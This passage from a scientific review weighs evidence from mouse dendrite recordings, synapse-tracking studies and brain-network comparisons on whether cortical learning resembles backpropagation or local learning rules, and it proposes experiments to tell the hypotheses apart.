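The researchers recorded calcium signals, which accompany electrical activity, both near the cell body and further up the apical dendrite. The two signals usually occurred together but differed in size. For each neuron, the researchers used a straight line to predict the size of the dendritic signal from that of the cell-body signal, then analyzed how far the recorded dendritic signal was above or below the prediction. Anesthesia, which weakens input from higher areas, strongly reduced these deviations.

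A linear classifier could use the deviations to tell rewarded from unrewarded trials 63% of the time and to predict success before it happened 57% of the time, both modestly above the 50% expected by chance. More importantly, the deviations differed in sign between P+ and P− neurons. The dendritic signal was relatively strong in P+ neurons while the grating was approaching the target, and in P− neurons while it was moving away. All six mice showed this pattern, and it remained when the comparison included only neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both situations.

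Francioni and colleagues then used light to activate inhibitory cells in the top layer of the cortex, which suppress the apical dendrites. This abolished the opposite signals and disrupted learning. Mark Harnett, who led the research, says in the McGovern Institute's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn* that this is the first biological evidence for neuron-specific instruction in the cortex. But the intervention was broad and also made calcium signals in the neurons less frequent, so learning may have failed partly for other reasons.

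A single broadcast can't explain opposite signals in neighbouring cells. The simplest local heads, which have fixed random weights, don't easily explain them either, because the researchers assigned the cells' roles at random on the first day, and a readout wired beforehand would have matched those roles only by chance.

The experiment doesn't distinguish a local loss from a global one, though. The angle of the grating depended directly on the recorded neurons, so the right correction was to increase the activity of every P+ neuron and decrease that of every P− neuron. Backpropagation would produce those corrections, but so would a local readout that had learned to predict the angle from nearby activity. Francioni and colleagues say that further experiments must establish whether each area calculates its own errors or receives them from other areas.

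Two other findings don't fit textbook backpropagation well. The dendritic signals followed the change in the error, not the error itself. Neurons that had no control over the grating also showed the pattern if their activity was correlated with that of a P+ or P− neuron. Under backpropagation, such a neuron would receive a signal only to the extent that it influenced the neurons that controlled the grating. The dendritic signal may depend on which cells tend to fire together as much as on what each cell contributes. Alternatively, the signals may help with the task from moment to moment and not guide synaptic changes at all.

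### Different rules on different branches

The mouse study inferred teaching signals from the activity of dendrites and didn't watch individual synapses change. In *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025) instead followed single synapses on neurons in the upper layers of the mouse motor cortex while the animals learned a movement. Over two weeks, the mice learned to press a lever when they heard a tone, for a reward of water (Dolan, 2025, *Different parts of the same neuron learn in different ways, study finds*). One sensor showed when a synapse received the transmitter glutamate, and another showed when the neuron was active.

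Synapses on the basal dendrites, near the cell body, tended to strengthen if they were active when the neuron fired, which is Hebbian learning. Synapses on the apical dendrites tended to strengthen if they were active together with nearby synapses. When Wright and colleagues prevented some neurons from firing, the basal synapses strengthened less, but the apical synapses changed as before.

This is a problem for any model in which every synapse on a neuron follows the same rule and depends on the cell's output. It is much weaker evidence about teaching signals, because the experiment didn't measure an error. A teaching signal from a local readout or a higher area could arrive through some of the neighbouring apical synapses, in which case their joint activity would already include it. The glutamate sensor detects the release of glutamate but not how strongly the receiving cell responds, a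 limitation noted in *Local and global predictors of synapse elimination during motor learning*, which used such a sensor in the same type of neuron.

A learning rule that uses only signals present at the synapse can still depend on one that comes from far away, as the third factor does in many of the rules above. So Grigore and colleagues, who train networks locally, read too much into the study when they cite it as evidence that neurons learn "entirely independently of a backward pass".

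Other work supports the idea that apical dendrites receive and store different information from the rest of the cell. Godenzini, Shai and Palmer (2022) taught mice to fear a sound and found that responses in the auditory cortex grew in the apical tufts (the outermost branches) but not in the basal dendrites (*Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity*). *Tuft Dendrite Spikes Are Accompanied by Selective Input From Distinct Functional Networks* reports that electrical spikes in the tufts of mouse frontal cortex neurons accompany prolonged input specific to that dendrite. These studies make the apical dendrite a good candidate for where a teaching signal arrives, but they don't identify the signal's source.

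### Comparisons with the visual cortex

A less direct approach is to train networks with different rules and see which becomes most like a brain. Kang and colleagues compared their ImageNet networks with primates using Brain-Score, a set of tests based on behavior and on recordings from two visual areas, V4 and the inferotemporal cortex. Backpropagation scored highest overall, followed by shared noise and then independent noise. Their accuracy on ImageNet followed the same order, so the scores may reflect how well each network learned more than which rule it used. Kang and colleagues caution that a high score doesn't show that a learning rule is biologically correct.

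Results from early visual areas are even harder to interpret. *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026) compared networks with human brain scans by measuring how much the responses to each pair of images differed in the network and in the brain, then correlating the two sets of differences. One pass over the training images reduced the match with V1 by 25% to 90%, depending on the learning rule. Backpropagation produced the largest increase in the match with an area that responds to objects, but the increase was small.

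In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of another and learns from the error. According to a correction at the top of the paper, this reduces the correlation with V1 more than backpropagation does. The abstract's figures come from before a defect was repaired. They show the correlation falling by 0.080 under backpropagation and by only about 0.04 under predictive coding, which the abstract presents as an advantage for local rules.

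*Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) also found that networks with random weights resembled V1 more than networks trained by backpropagation did. If a network can match V1 without learning anything, the match must come largely from its architecture and can't show how the brain learns. The trained networks also differed in how well they classified test images, with 56.7% correct for predictive coding and 38.8% for feedback alignment.

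None of these three comparisons includes a network trained with local classifiers. A fair comparison would need networks with the same architecture and about the same accuracy. It would also be better if it compared how responses change during learning, because different learning rules can lead to similar responses through different changes.

### Experiments that would separate the hypotheses

Under a local loss, a neuron's teaching signal depends only on its own area and the target, whereas under backpropagation it depends on how higher areas use the neuron's output. The table gives the predictions for three possible experiments.

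| Experiment | Local readout in each area | Errors from higher areas | One broadcast signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence part of a higher area during training and record the lower neurons that project to it | Their teaching signal stays | Their teaching signal shrinks | The signal stays, and is the same for all neurons |
| Compare when the signal arrives in different areas | At similar times | Later in lower areas | At similar times |
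| Block connections from higher areas just after each trial | The signal survives, unless the label uses those connections | The signal disappears | The signal survives |

Silencing part of a higher area would be the most direct test. In the one-neuron-per-layer network described at the start, setting the last weight to zero makes the first layer's error zero, because the first layer can no longer affect the output. A classifier attached to the first layer would return the same error as before. In an animal, the experiment would compare neighbouring neurons in the lower area, some of which project to the silenced cells and others elsewhere. A general effect of the silencing, such as reduced attention, should affect both groups.

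The task would need a correct answer that doesn't depend on the animal's own neural activity, as in sorting pictures. In a brain-computer interface task, silencing the higher area could also change how the lower area's activity relates to success, and a local readout would then adjust to that change.

Measuring when an error signal reaches each area requires faster recordings than those of Francioni and colleagues, who captured about 15 images a second at each depth. An error could cross several areas in the 67 milliseconds between images. Electrodes are fast enough, but using them to record from both a cell body and its distant dendrites is difficult in a behaving animal.

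Blocking the connections from higher areas is the easiest of the three to misinterpret. The label has to reach the lower areas somehow, and it might travel through these connections. Blocking them would then stop local learning too.

Another test would be to train an animal on a task that greedy training can't learn. Suppose a mouse gets a reward when a picture contains either stripes or a bright background, but not both. If all four combinations are equally common, neither feature alone predicts the reward. In an area that represents the two features separately, errors from a linear readout would not, on average, sharpen the responses to either feature. Errors from a higher area that combines the features could sharpen them. If the responses did sharpen as the mouse learned, a linear readout could not be the only source of the teaching signal, but a readout with its own hidden layer could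 be.
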